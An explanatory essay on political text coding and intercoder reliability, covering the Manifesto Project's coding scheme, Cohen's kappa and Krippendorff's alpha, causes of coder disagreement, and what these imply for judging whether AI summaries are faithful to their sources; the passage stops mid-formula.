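# What political text coding teaches about judging whether a language model is faithful to its source

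## Coding documents, judging faithfulness and measuring agreement

Political text coding turns documents into data. Researchers ask people to read party manifestos, speeches, laws or news reports and mark each passage with a label from a fixed list. The researchers then count the labels to compare parties, follow a government's priorities over the years or place politicians on a left-right scale. A coder is a person or computer model that assigns the labels by following a codebook, the written rules for what each label means and when to apply it.

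Two trained coders with the same codebook and the same manifesto will often label the same sentence differently, and political scientists have spent decades measuring this disagreement and trying to reduce it. Language models now summarize documents and answer questions about them for a very large public, and critics charge that the models misrepresent their sources. Anyone who judges whether a summary does so is, like a coder, reading a text under a rule. If careful readers disagree about what a passage supports, then a mismatch between a model's summary and one reader's interpretation is weak evidence against the model.

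A summary or answer is faithful when the document it draws on supports its claims. A faithful summary of a mistaken report repeats the mistakes, so a summary can be faithful without being true. AI researchers also use the word in a different sense, to describe written reasoning that reflects the computation behind a model's answer.

### From a document to a number

In *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, Benoit (2011) divides the work into steps. Researchers choose the documents, cut them into units, label each unit, reduce the labels to a summary figure and draw conclusions from it. Each step involves choices that change the result.

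Benoit's practice text is a five-sentence passage from a manifesto of New Zealand's National Party. The Manifesto Project, which codes election programmes, divides text into quasi-sentences, which are sentences or parts of sentences that make a single statement. The passage has seven. One sentence contains three, because it calls joblessness a waste of productive effort, backs full employment and upholds the dignity of labour. In the official coding, these fall under productivity, economic goals and support for labour groups, respectively. The next sentence, which rejects unemployment as a tool of economic management, is also coded under labour groups. A reader could reasonably file it under economic goals instead, alongside the statement on full employment.

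The official coding is a reference label, the label that a test treats as correct. Researchers often call such a label the gold standard, which can make it sound more certain than it is. Whoever chose it usually had more experience than the coders being tested, but relied on the same kind of reading.

Combining the labels into a score also requires a rule. Suppose a manifesto has 100 units, of which 30 are right-wing, 10 left-wing and 60 neither. The Manifesto Project's left-right index subtracts the left-wing share from the right-wing share, which gives 20. Other researchers divide the same difference by only the 40 left- or right-wing units, which gives 50. Benoit points out that under the Project's formula, extra passages on unrelated subjects move a party's score towards the centre even if its positions stay the same.

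### Judging a summary as a form of coding

A judge here is a person or model that decides whether an output is faithful to its source. The judge compares a claim with a text and picks a label, so the judge is a coder and faces every choice that a manifesto researcher faces.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, set out the choices with unusual care. Their unit is the sentence. Their codebook takes the form of a decision tree, and it can be put in the notation of logic, with D for the document, s for the sentence, E for knowledge of the world outside the document and ⊨ for "implies":

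- If s states no fact, as with an offer to explain more, the coder sets it aside.
- If D ⊨ s, the document supports the sentence. The coder also records whether the support is explicit or takes an inference.
- If D ⊨ not-s, the sentence contradicts the document.
- If D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do, the sentence is "Out-Dependent".
- If s does not contradict D, and even D and E together do not imply it, the sentence is fabricated.

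A final label, "Ambiguous", covers sentences that have several readings which would each earn a different label.

The Out-Dependent label exists because of cases like this one. A news report states that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A careful reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will see a paraphrase, but an equally careful reader who doesn't know this won't find the claim anywhere in the report.

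Most codebooks for faithfulness don't settle this case, and those that do settle it differently. Under the guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), judges check each claim against the source first, and may then use credible outside references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted. The Nicklaus sentence passes under that rule but fails under one that allows only the source. The choice of rule affects many sentences. Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of the sentences in their collection of model summaries, averaged over models, were Out-Dependent, so the verdict on them depends on the codebook. That share is larger than the roughly 6% of sentences by GPT-5, then among the strongest models, that were outright unfaithful.

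The choice of unit matters as much. The flag rate is the share of outputs that judges mark as misrepresenting the source. Ding and colleagues' collection has 2,044 sentences in 412 summaries, or about five per summary. If 6% of sentences were unfaithful and the errors fell independently, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence. A critic could report the same mistakes as a flag rate of 6% by counting sentences or about 27% by counting summaries.

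The higher figure assumes that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Research on summarization has generally defined faithfulness that way. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether human judges apply this definition when they give a summary a single overall label. They took four widely used collections of summaries with such labels and had five language models label every sentence separately. They then combined the sentence labels either by taking the minimum, which follows the definition, or by taking the mean. A three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. In two collections, the human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models. In the other two, the mean did better for three of the five models.

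The correlations are low, from 0.07 to 0.47, so neither rule describes the human labels well. The comparison also depends on the models' sentence labels, which contain errors. A manual check gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five models had labelled at least one sentence unfaithful. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. In a sample of them, a human reviewer checked 78 of the disputed sentences against the source and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The original judges had either missed these errors or forgiven them, so a reference label of "faithful" on these summaries often means something closer to "mostly faithful".

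### The same coder again, two coders, and a coder against a reference

Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same result when repeated. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three tests of reliability by the kinds of error each can detect.

- *Stability.* The same coder labels the same texts again after some time. Differences show that the coder is inconsistent. This is the weakest test, since a coder with an odd understanding of the codebook can apply it in the same odd way every time.
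- *Reproducibility.* Two or more coders work independently on the same texts with the same codebook. Differences now reflect both inconsistency within each coder and disagreement between them. Intercoder reliability is the usual name for what this test measures.
- *Accuracy.* The researcher compares a coder's labels with reference labels. This test also catches errors that all the coders share, provided that the reference is free of them.

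Krippendorff prefers reproducibility in practice because of that proviso. Trusted standards for coding are rare, and where one exists for a whole body of text, there is little reason to code the text again. Tests of AI judges have the same problem. A model that correctly spots one false sentence in a long summary will get a lower accuracy score if the human who made the reference label missed that sentence.

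Reproducibility depends on coders working independently. Krippendorff warns that researchers who choose their acquaintances as coders, train them without documenting the training, or let them settle doubtful cases by consensus will record agreement that outsiders could not reproduce. Ding and colleagues used two coders, both graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI. The second reviewed existing labels, and both then reconsidered any label that conflicted with the output of a panel of five language models. This is a sensible way to produce good reference labels, but it cannot show how often two strangers with the same codebook would agree.

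Agreement between coders also does not show that their labels are valid, meaning that they capture what they are meant to measure. Benoit jokingly proposes a perfectly reliable procedure, which is to file every unit of every text under "Economic growth: positive". All coders would agree, but the data would be worthless. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, observe that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

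Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, show that agreement between coders guarantees little about their accuracy. If two coders agree on a share *a* of the documents, their average accuracy is highest when both are right every time they agree and one is right every time they differ. It is then *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, or (1 + *a*)/2, so coders who agree 70% of the time can be at most 85% accurate on average. With three or more labels to choose from, they could also agree 70% of the time and both be wrong about every document. We wouldn't expect trained coders to do that badly, but that expectation comes from what we know about the coders and the task, not from their rate of agreement.

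### Formulas for agreement

Percent agreement is the number of units on which two coders chose the same label, divided by the number of units. It is hard to interpret because coders who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. If there were two equally common labels, they would match on half the units, and if there were three, they would match on a third.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement that chance would produce:

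kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which the coders' agreement did exceed it. For each label, the share of units to which one coder gave it is multiplied by the share to which the other coder gave it, and Ae is the sum of these products.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

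Here Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, pools all coders' labels and defines De as the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool differ. For yes-or-no labels, with *n* labels in the pool, *n*₀ of them "no" and *n*₁ "yes", De = 2*n*₀*n*₁ / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

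Benoit gives an example with invented data in which two coders read ten articles and mark each one yes or no. Coder A says yes to articles 1 and 2. Coder B says yes to articles 2, 3, 6 and 8. Both say yes to article 2 and no to articles 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, so they agree on six of the ten. Percent agreement is 60%, which seems moderately good.

Alpha is calculated from the pooled 20 labels, 14 of them no and 6 yes. Expected disagreement is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Observed disagreement is 0.4, so alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. For kappa, both coders would say yes by chance on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of articles and no on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Expected agreement is therefore 56%, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.56)/0.44, or 0.091.

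Both figures are close to zero because the coders' picks overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Coder A picked two of the ten articles and coder B picked four. They had one article in common, compared with an average of 0.8 if coder B had picked four at random.

Kappa and alpha calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each coder's own distribution of labels, while alpha pools the labels from all coders. If one coder is strict and another lenient, kappa's expected agreement falls, so the coefficient rises for the same observed agreement. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a serious fault because systematic differences between coders are a kind of unreliability that researchers want to detect. Artstein and Poesio agree that pooled coefficients suit this purpose better, but add that the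 difference between the two kinds of coefficient is usually small and shrinks as the number of coders grows.

Alpha has two practical advantages as well. It works with any number of coders and with missing labels, and it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate the second point with five readers who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.76 if the points are treated as ranks, but 0.48 if they are treated as unrelated labels, with every mismatch counted in full. Anyone who reports agreement on a five-point scale of faithfulness has to make the same choice, and readers can't interpret the number without knowing which option was chosen.

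### What happens when one label is rare

Most sentences in a good model's summaries are faithful, so judges seldom have reason to flag one. This strongly affects kappa and alpha. In each case in the table, two judges read the same 100 items and agree on 90 of them, and only the number of items they flag changes.

| Items each judge flags | Both flag | Neither flags | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
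|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The top and bottom rows follow an example in *The Kappa Statistic* by Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), who regard the result as a defect. They think coders who agree on 90 items of 100 are in substantial agreement however common the labels are, and they recommend also reporting 2Ao − 1, which is 0.80 in all three rows. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. When nearly every item belongs under one label, coders can agree almost always without telling the labels apart, so the real test is whether they agree about the rare one. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the share of one coder's rare-label items that the other coder also gives that label. In the table those shares are 90%, 50% and zero.

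Artstein and Poesio's argument is stronger when the charge is misrepresentation, because the rare label is the accusation. In the middle row, an item flagged by one judge has an even chance of being passed by the other. A report that the judges agreed 90% of the time would be accurate but would hide this. The low kappa should not discredit all the labels, though, because both judges passed 85 of the 100 items and the figures give no reason to doubt those verdicts. In a chapter on agreement between annotators, Artstein points out that one coefficient for a whole project can mask differences between items, labels and coders, and he recommends examining the underlying pattern of agreement.

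### Thresholds

Researchers in computational linguistics mostly follow Klaus Krippendorff, who suggested in 1980 that agreement values above 0.8 show good reliability and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio recount that he offered the lower figure very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers tend to use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch, which labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". On that scale a kappa of 0.65 is substantial agreement, although in content analysis it would be too low for even tentative conclusions.

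These cut-offs are conventions with no calculation behind them. Di Eugenio and Glass describe two coders who label 150 uses of the word "okay" and agree on 125. Cohen's kappa is 0.672, and a version that pools the coders gives 0.663, so whether the same data clear the 0.67 cut-off depends on which version is used. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistical notes, sensibly says that good agreement depends on how the labels will be used. A 30% flag rate can support the claim that errors are common even if the judges disagree a good deal, but ranking two models whose flag rates differ by one percentage point requires much closer agreement.

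Thresholds also affect how researchers behave. In the usual routine, as Grimmer and colleagues describe it, a team writes a codebook, has two assistants try it on a few documents, finds the agreement too low, revises the categories, retrains the assistants and starts on new documents. The team repeats this until agreement reaches the customary level, around 70% to 80% in most fields, and then ignores the remaining disagreement. Grimmer and colleagues object only to this last step, because unless agreement is nearly perfect, the remaining errors can still distort the proportions the researchers wanted to know.

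### Why careful readers disagree

Agreement coefficients measure how much coders differ, but not why. Scholars have drawn up many lists of reasons for disagreement. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares several of these lists and finds that their top-level categories overlap heavily. Most of the reasons fall into four groups: slips, gaps in the codebook, the reader's prior beliefs, and text that supports more than one reading.

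The best worked examples come from natural language inference, a task very close to judging faithfulness. Coders read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 450 such pairs and sorted the sources of disagreement by hand. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 people for each pair.

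*Slips* are failures to apply a rule that the coder knows. A tired coder skips a word or forgets a definition. Some slips are so natural that nearly everybody makes them. One premise in the collection states that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty. The hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report", although the premise mentions no report. Strictly, the hypothesis does not follow, but 97 of 100 people said that it did. Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that readers overlook or forgive small additions of this kind, and note that these coders had passed several rounds of screening. Coders can therefore agree almost perfectly on a label that is wrong on a strict reading. A summary can contain the same kind of error if it invents an attribution for a correct fact.

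Gaps in the codebook leave coders to make up their own rules. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of labeling the names in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided". Coders may call Berlin a place or an organization, and both labels follow the instructions unless the codebook covers cities that stand for governments. In an example from Jiang and de Marneffe's collection, the premise mentions a building that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, put up for her father, who served as Mughal prime minister. The hypothesis is that her husband served as Mughal prime minister. This is a contradiction if coders should assume that both sentences refer to the same office-holder. If the two men might have held the office at different times, the premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. The instructions did not settle which reading to use. Of the 100 coders, 31 chose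 contradiction, 45 chose neither, and 24 thought that the hypothesis followed. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats such gaps as flaws in task design that clearer instructions can fix.

*Prior beliefs* matter when the text leaves a step for the reader to fill in. In another pair, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. Of 100 people asked whether it follows that Sir James thinks it absurd, 63 said it does, 35 said it neither follows nor is contradicted, and 2 saw a contradiction. The answer depends on what a reader believes about nods and on how likely an inference must be before it counts as support. The golf fan and the non-fan differ over the green jacket in the same way. In political texts, readers can fill in the missing step from what they already think of the party.

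*Text that supports more than one reading* divides people who share all their beliefs and follow the same rules. Ding and colleagues found a summary that says a Chinese factory was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but gives no date for the move. English grammar lets "in 2007" refer to either event, so the sentence is faithful if it dates the protests and invents a date if it dates the relocation. Vague words have a similar effect. A premise in the inference collection describes a venue as not large enough, though about 40,000 people squeezed in. When asked whether it follows that the place doesn't hold many people, three of the five original coders said yes and two saw a contradiction.

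Real disagreements between coders rarely have a single cause. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute the disagreement over the nod to uncertain meaning, but it could equally come from a codebook that doesn't say how probable an inference must be. Careless coders, a missing rule or an ambiguous sentence can each produce the same 60 to 40 split. The practical way to tell these causes apart is to try a remedy and see whether the coders then agree. A second look should catch careless mistakes, and a new rule should resolve disagreements caused by a missing one. More context helps with some sentences that seem ambiguous. For example, *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* mentions slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, which a coder can classify only after learning who wrote them.

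### Reducible and irreducible disagreement

Disagreement is reducible if clearer rules, training, more context or discussion removes it. Irreducible disagreement is what remains among careful readers after researchers have tried those remedies. The amount that remains depends on the task and on what researchers have tried, so it is not a fixed property of the text.

The factory sentence shows how agreement depends on the task. If the only labels are faithful and unfaithful, careful readers will keep disagreeing about it. Adding the label "Ambiguous", as Ding and colleagues did, lets the same readers agree that the sentence has two readings, only one of which the source supports. They no longer have to make a choice that the text cannot settle.

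A codebook can also remove disagreement by imposing a rule. If coders had to attach every date to the nearest noun, they would agree perfectly about the factory. But the label would not necessarily be more valid, because ordinary readers of the summary don't have the codebook, and some of them would still get the date of the move wrong.

Any figure for irreducible disagreement is provisional, because it depends on what the team has already tried. A team that has rewritten its instructions but never let its coders talk to one another cannot know how much of the remaining disagreement discussion would resolve. But Krippendorff warns that consensus inflates agreement, because a coder may give way to a confident colleague without being persuaded. A cleaner test is to let coders discuss one set of texts and then have them label a new set independently. If they now agree more often, they have learned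 something they can apply to other texts.

When a language model is accused of misrepresenting its source, the relevant figure is the disagreement baseline, which is how often competent human readers disagree on the same task and texts. Using a baseline from a different task is risky. Two people who disagree about whether a manifesto sentence concerns productivity or labour groups may agree immediately that a summary gives the wrong year, so applying the baseline for coding sentences to checking dates would lead us to excuse far too many errors.

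## Experiments that recode party manifestos

*Issues and Challenges in Estimating Political Preferences from Text* (Benoit, 2009) reports that the Manifesto Project's dataset covers more than 3,000 programmes from over 650 parties in 52 countries. Nearly every programme was coded only once, by a single person, so the dataset can't show how often another trained coder would have chosen the same labels.

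Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, asked trained coders to label two texts for which the Project had already published reference labels. They concluded that mislabelling was "a serious and systemic problem" in the Project's data. Much of the argument about that data is about whether such errors cancel out when researchers add up hundreds of labels to get one score. An auditor who adds up verdicts on an AI system's answers faces the same question.

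### How a manifesto becomes a score

The researchers who founded the Project in 1979 coded the first manifestos themselves and settled problems in long group discussions. From 1989 the WZB, a social science institute in Berlin, paid to hire coders, who needed written rules because they had missed those discussions. The WZB still runs the Project, and *Manifesto Project Dataset* (Lehmann, Franzmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the University of Göttingen as a second base since November 2022. The relevant edition of the rules for the recoding experiment is *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), which contains both test texts.

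The coder first cuts each paragraph into quasi-sentences, one for each political idea. A promise to cut taxes and shrink the army makes two. A sentence that calls for strong armed forces because the country wants freedom also makes two, since freedom and military strength are separate goals. A promise to ban chemical weapons, refuse cruise missiles and negotiate the removal of nuclear bases makes three, even though all three concern disarmament. But a single argument remains one quasi-sentence, however long it is.

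Coders then give each unit one of 56 categories, grouped into seven policy domains, though some statements about European policy get two categories. Volkens wants coders to find a category if at all possible, so even a sentence that says little by itself usually gets one. For example, if a party promises to defend farmers, announces that it has several measures in mind and then promises higher payments to farmers, the announcement counts as another statement about agriculture.

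Often more than one category fits a statement. The section heading may settle the choice, and if it doesn't, the handbook has rules of precedence. A policy position normally takes priority over a social group, so a promise of social security for workers belongs under welfare, not labour groups. Specific policies also take priority over two broad categories, Economic Goals and Political Authority, the second of which covers a party's general claims that it is fit to govern or that its opponents are not. Coders should label what a statement says, not what they think it will lead to, and write to the supervisor when they can't decide.

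The left-right index uses 26 of the 56 categories:

- *Right:* support for the military, freedom and human rights, support for the constitution, political authority, free enterprise, economic incentives, opposition to protectionism, economic orthodoxy, limits on welfare, support for the national way of life, traditional morality, law and order, and social harmony.
- *Left:* anti-imperialism, opposition to the military, peace, internationalism, democracy, market regulation, economic planning, protectionism, a controlled economy, nationalisation, welfare expansion, education expansion, and support for labour groups.

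The other 30 categories affect the score only by adding to the total number of units. In a text of N units, a coder who moves one label from "neither" to the right raises the score by 100/N points. Moving one from left to right raises it by 200/N. If the coder confuses two categories on the same side, the score does not change.

### Seven units from New Zealand

The short National Party passage from Benoit's slides shows how many of these decisions are open to argument. The table gives the reference label for each of the passage's seven units and, where there is one, another label that a reasonable coder might choose.

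| Statement | Reference label | Effect on index | Another possible label | Effect on index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-figure inflation will wreck the economy | Economic Orthodoxy | Right | Economic Goals | None |
| Fighting price rises is the main economic task | Economic Orthodoxy | Right | Economic Goals | None |
| Joblessness wastes productive effort | Productivity | None | Economic Goals | None |
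| The party backs full employment | Economic Goals | None | Labour Groups | Left |
| The party backs the dignity of labour | Labour Groups | Left | – | – |
| Unemployment is no tool of economic management | Labour Groups | Left | Economic Goals | None |
| A development council will return, and consultation with it | Corporatism | None | Economic Planning | Left |

With the reference labels, the passage has two right-wing units and two left-wing ones, so it scores 0. A coder who disagreed only about the sixth unit would get +14, and one who disagreed only about the seventh, because a National Development Council sounds like a planning body, would get −14. The passage has only seven units, so each choice matters much more than it would in a full manifesto.

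The handbook doesn't make clear how to code the sixth unit. If Economic Goals counts as a policy position, it takes priority over a social group, and the sentence belongs under Economic Goals. But anything more specific takes priority over Economic Goals, which would put the sentence under Labour Groups. The reference follows the second rule. In the handbook's British sample, however, the statement that unemployment is a scandal has the label Economic Goals, so a coder who had studied both samples might reasonably be unsure how to code another party's criticism of unemployment.

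Coders could also defend other ways of dividing the passage. The reference treats "full employment and the dignity of labour" as two ideas, but a coder who thought they were the same idea would have six units instead of seven. The reference also keeps the last sentence whole, although it promises both to restore a council and to resume consultation. A coder who split that sentence would have eight units.

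### The recoding experiment

For their main test, Mikhaylov and colleagues gave coders two texts already divided into units, so the coders did not have to divide them. One text was from the 1983 manifesto of Britain's Liberal/SDP Alliance, and the other was the longer National Party extract that contains the passage above. The coders were trained and experienced, and they worked online. Benoit's *Day 6* (2012) shows results from 17 of them for the British text and 12 for the New Zealand one.

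The researchers then compared the coders with one another to test reproducibility, and with the reference labels to test accuracy. For the accuracy test, they calculated Cohen's kappa separately for each coder so that one poor coder would not lower the figure for everyone. They also estimated how reliable each category was.

The test was generous to the Project in several ways. The researchers threw out the worst set of results to be as fair as possible to it. Coders couldn't disagree about where units began and ended. Both texts were practice exercises in the Project's handbook, with the answers printed in the margin, so some coders had probably seen the correct labels during training. Agreement on a manifesto that nobody had coded before might well be lower.

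Other features of the experiment could have made the coders look worse than they were. They were volunteers, and people may take less care over an online test than over work for which the Project pays them. They read extracts rather than whole manifestos. The Project hires coders in the countries whose parties they code, so many probably worked in English less often than in their own language. None of this is reason to dismiss the result, which Mikhaylov and colleagues found serious enough to recommend a much simpler scheme, but it makes the experiment an imperfect guide to the error rate in the published data.

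Volkens describes the Project's own controls. Before coding a real manifesto, each new coder had to divide and label a 1966 campaign speech by the leader of Australia's Country Party. The supervisor compared the result with her own and decided whether the two were close enough, but the instructions set no threshold. Coders also had to record every decision that the handbook didn't cover. These controls should catch coders who have misunderstood the scheme. They are less useful for measuring how often two coders would agree independently, because a coder who sends each hard case to the supervisor gets the supervisor's answer.

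The dataset does report a "reliability" coefficient, which Benoit explains comes from the training document, an Australian speech. For each category, the Project takes the percentage of the text that the coder put there and the percentage that Andrea Volkens put there in the reference version, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of percentages. If a coder's only mistakes are to put ten statements about pensions under education and ten about education under pensions, every percentage still matches the reference and the correlation is perfect. Any one text also leaves many of the 56 categories empty, and leaving the same ones empty as Volkens raises a coder's correlation. A high coefficient therefore shows that the coder's totals resembled Volkens's on one speech, but not that the coder labelled individual statements correctly, either there or in the manifestos that followed.

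### Which labels get confused

Mikhaylov and colleagues estimated a misclassification matrix because two equally unreliable categories can distort a score by very different amounts. Each row is a correct category, according to the reference, and each column is a category that coders chose. Each entry is the probability that coders assign a unit from the row's category to the column's category. A perfect coder's matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else.

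An invented example with only three labels shows what can be done with one. A text has 100 units, of which 40 are right-wing, 20 left-wing and 40 neither, so its true score is 20. The coders' habits are as follows:

| Correct label | Coded right | Coded neither | Coded left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Neither | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Left | 0% | 20% | 80% |

On average these coders will find 28 + 4 + 0 = 32 right-wing units and 2 + 4 + 16 = 22 left-wing ones. The score falls from 20 to 10, although the coders label 76 of the 100 units correctly. If researchers know the matrix, they can run the calculation backwards to estimate the true shares. The Rogan-Gladen correction does this for a test with two outcomes.

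The broad categories cause much of the error. Benoit singles out Political Authority as especially error-prone, and the British text shows why. One sentence accuses Margaret Thatcher's government of standing idly by while it hopes the market will bring back lost jobs. The reference label is Political Authority because the sentence attacks an opponent's competence, and the index counts that category as right-wing. A coder who read the sentence as a call for state intervention would choose a left-wing category. Both are sensible readings of a sentence that attacks a Conservative government from the left, and in a text of 107 units the choice between them moves the score by almost two points.

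Social Harmony has the same weakness. It covers appeals to national unity, such as "We are all in it together", and the index counts it as right-wing. The handbook's reference labels put 21 of the British text's 107 units there and another eight under Political Authority. In all, 48 units count as right-wing and 24 as left-wing, for a score of 22.4. If the 21 Social Harmony units didn't count as right-wing, the score would be 2.8. So a centrist alliance whose main message was that the two big parties should stop fighting gets a clearly right-wing score, mainly because of a category that many readers wouldn't associate with the right.

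This is a problem of validity, so better coders would not fix it. They could all agree about Social Harmony and the score would still be doubtful. Reliability suffers too, because vague appeals to unity are hard to distinguish from attacks on divisive opponents and from statements about industrial relations or democracy at work. Confusing Social Harmony with Political Authority does not change the index, because both are on the right. Confusing it with Democracy, which is on the left, shifts the index by two steps each time.

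Simplifying the scheme, as Mikhaylov and colleagues recommend, would remove many of these choices. But the dataset is meant to compare parties over decades, and new scores would not be comparable with older ones unless somebody recoded the old manifestos or found a reliable way to convert their labels. Benoit calls the choice between keeping old data comparable and designing the best scheme "The Big Problem" of this kind of research. In *Data quality in content analysis*, members of the Project argue that tools for checking quality have to suit the texts and the concepts being measured. Their coders translate goals that differ from one party and country to another into abstract categories that must stay the same everywhere. The difficulty of this task gives some reason to expect more disagreement than in simpler coding, but it doesn't make the disagreement harmless.

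Coders left to themselves tend to complicate coding schemes. Volkens reports that coders created more than 80 subcategories for countries moving from communism to democracy, and that the Project later merged 30 of these back into the main scheme because they were almost empty. She warns that even trained coders will invent a new subcategory for one or two statements.

### Whether the errors cancel out

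Few researchers care about the label on one sentence. They want to know where a party stands, and the best argument for the Project's data is that a score based on hundreds of labels can be accurate even if many of them are wrong. This is true if the errors don't push the score in one direction overall.

In a simplified example, a coder gets 200 of a manifesto's 1,000 units wrong, and each error moves the count one unit to the left or right. If the two directions are equally likely, the errors mostly cancel, and the score is typically off by about 1.4 points. If 60% of the errors go left, the score is on average 4 points too far left. In a manifesto ten times as long, with the same error rates, the random error shrinks to less than half a point, but the average leftward error is still 4 points.

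One of the tests in Benoit's slides suggests that the second kind can be large. The reference score for the text was 25.2, but the coders' median score was 5.96, about 19 points further left. Random slips would scatter coders on both sides of the reference and leave the median close to it. To produce a gap that large in a text as long as the British extract, a coder would have to move a net total of about 21 units from the right to "neither", or about 10 from right to left.

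Careless labelling alone is an unlikely explanation. If coders labelled some of the units at random, with left and right equally likely, and got the rest right, the score would shrink towards zero in proportion to the share labelled at random. They would have to label about 76% of the text at random to bring the score from 25.2 down to 5.96, and nobody who had passed even a lenient entry test would do that. More probably, many of the coders read some class of statements differently from the person who produced the reference, perhaps by reading attacks on Thatcher as calls for intervention.

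The coders weren't necessarily wrong. The reference was one person's coding, even if she wrote the handbook and knew the scheme better than anyone. When most trained coders differ from an expert in the same direction, they may share a misunderstanding, or the expert may be following conventions that aren't in the written rules. The distinction matters little in practice for the Project, because the published scores depend on who did the coding either way. It matters more in a test of an AI model, where the model would be marked wrong for not following an expert's unwritten conventions.

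An accurate total also doesn't show that individual accusations are correct. If judges wrongly flag 20 faithful summaries and wrongly pass 20 unfaithful ones, the flag rate will still be right.

The handbook's New Zealand labels suggest how fragile a score can be even when coders don't disagree. They contain 12 right-wing and 26 left-wing units out of 73, which gives −19.2. The reference score for the test version in Benoit's slides is −18.1, and removing one left-wing unit would account for the difference. The corresponding figures for the British text are 22.4 and 20.5, and moving one label from right to left would close almost the whole gap. Differences of one or two points on extracts of this length therefore should not be interpreted.

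The National Party is a centre-right party, and its left-wing score is due to the choice of extracts. Of the 26 left-wing units, 22 come from a section on pensions. Without that section the score would be +16.7. This doesn't affect the comparison between coders, who all read the same text, but it shows how much the index depends on the space a party gives to a subject. In the 2009 lecture Benoit objects to this on linguistic grounds, arguing that position does not increase linearly with repetition. He and his colleagues prefer the logarithm of the ratio of right-wing to left-wing units, on which going from 10 to 20 right-wing statements counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. This reduces the effect of repetition but doesn't correct mislabelled units.

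### How many units there are

Outside the experiment, coders have to divide the manifesto into units themselves, and their unit counts differ. Benoit's slides show the totals that coders reached on the Project's training document after reading the same instructions. The standard deviation was 19 units, and he describes the variation as about 10% either way.

Two coders can find different numbers of units and still get the same score. If one finds 10% more than the other, spread evenly over the text, all the shares stay the same. The score changes only when a coder splits some subjects more finely than others, which can easily happen in the pension section. One sentence there sets the pension at 65% of the average wage in the first year, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. The reference coding has three statements in favour of welfare here. A coder who applied the rule that one argument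 is one unit, however long, could count one. The score for the whole text would then be −16.9 instead of −19.2, even though both coders agree about what the party is promising.

The experiment used texts that were already divided, so its agreement figures don't measure disagreement about where to divide them. Researchers can remove this disagreement by having a computer split the text at full stops, an approach that Benoit and others have tested on manifestos. Judges who count the claims in an AI summary can also disagree about where to divide it, since a sentence with three numbers may contain one claim or three.

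### Chance in the writing and chance in the coding

Even with perfect coders, a manifesto would not be an exact measure of a party's position. In his 2009 lecture, Benoit describes two random steps between the position, which outsiders can't observe, and the data. First, the party's writers produce a text to convey the position. On another day, the same writers would have conveyed the same position in somewhat different sentences and given some subjects a little more room. Then a coder labels the text, and another coder would have labeled it somewhat differently.

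*Treating words as data with error* (Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov, 2009) deals with the first step by bootstrapping, which uses the manifesto to simulate others that the party might have written. A computer draws quasi-sentences at random from the coded text, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has as many as the original. Some quasi-sentences therefore appear more than once in the new text and others not at all. The computer calculates the new text's left-right score, repeats this many times and records how widely the scores vary.

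The British Conservatives' 1997 manifesto has a published score of 25.7, with a 95% interval from 20.7 to 31.4. If another manifesto had an interval of similar width, the two scores would need to differ by about 7 or 8 points before chance variation in the writing became an unlikely explanation. A researcher who found a 5-point change in the party's score between two elections could not safely conclude that its position had changed.

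A formula gives nearly the same answer as the bootstrap when the number of units is fixed. Write *r* for the share of right-wing units, *l* for the share of left-wing units and *n* for the number of units. Then

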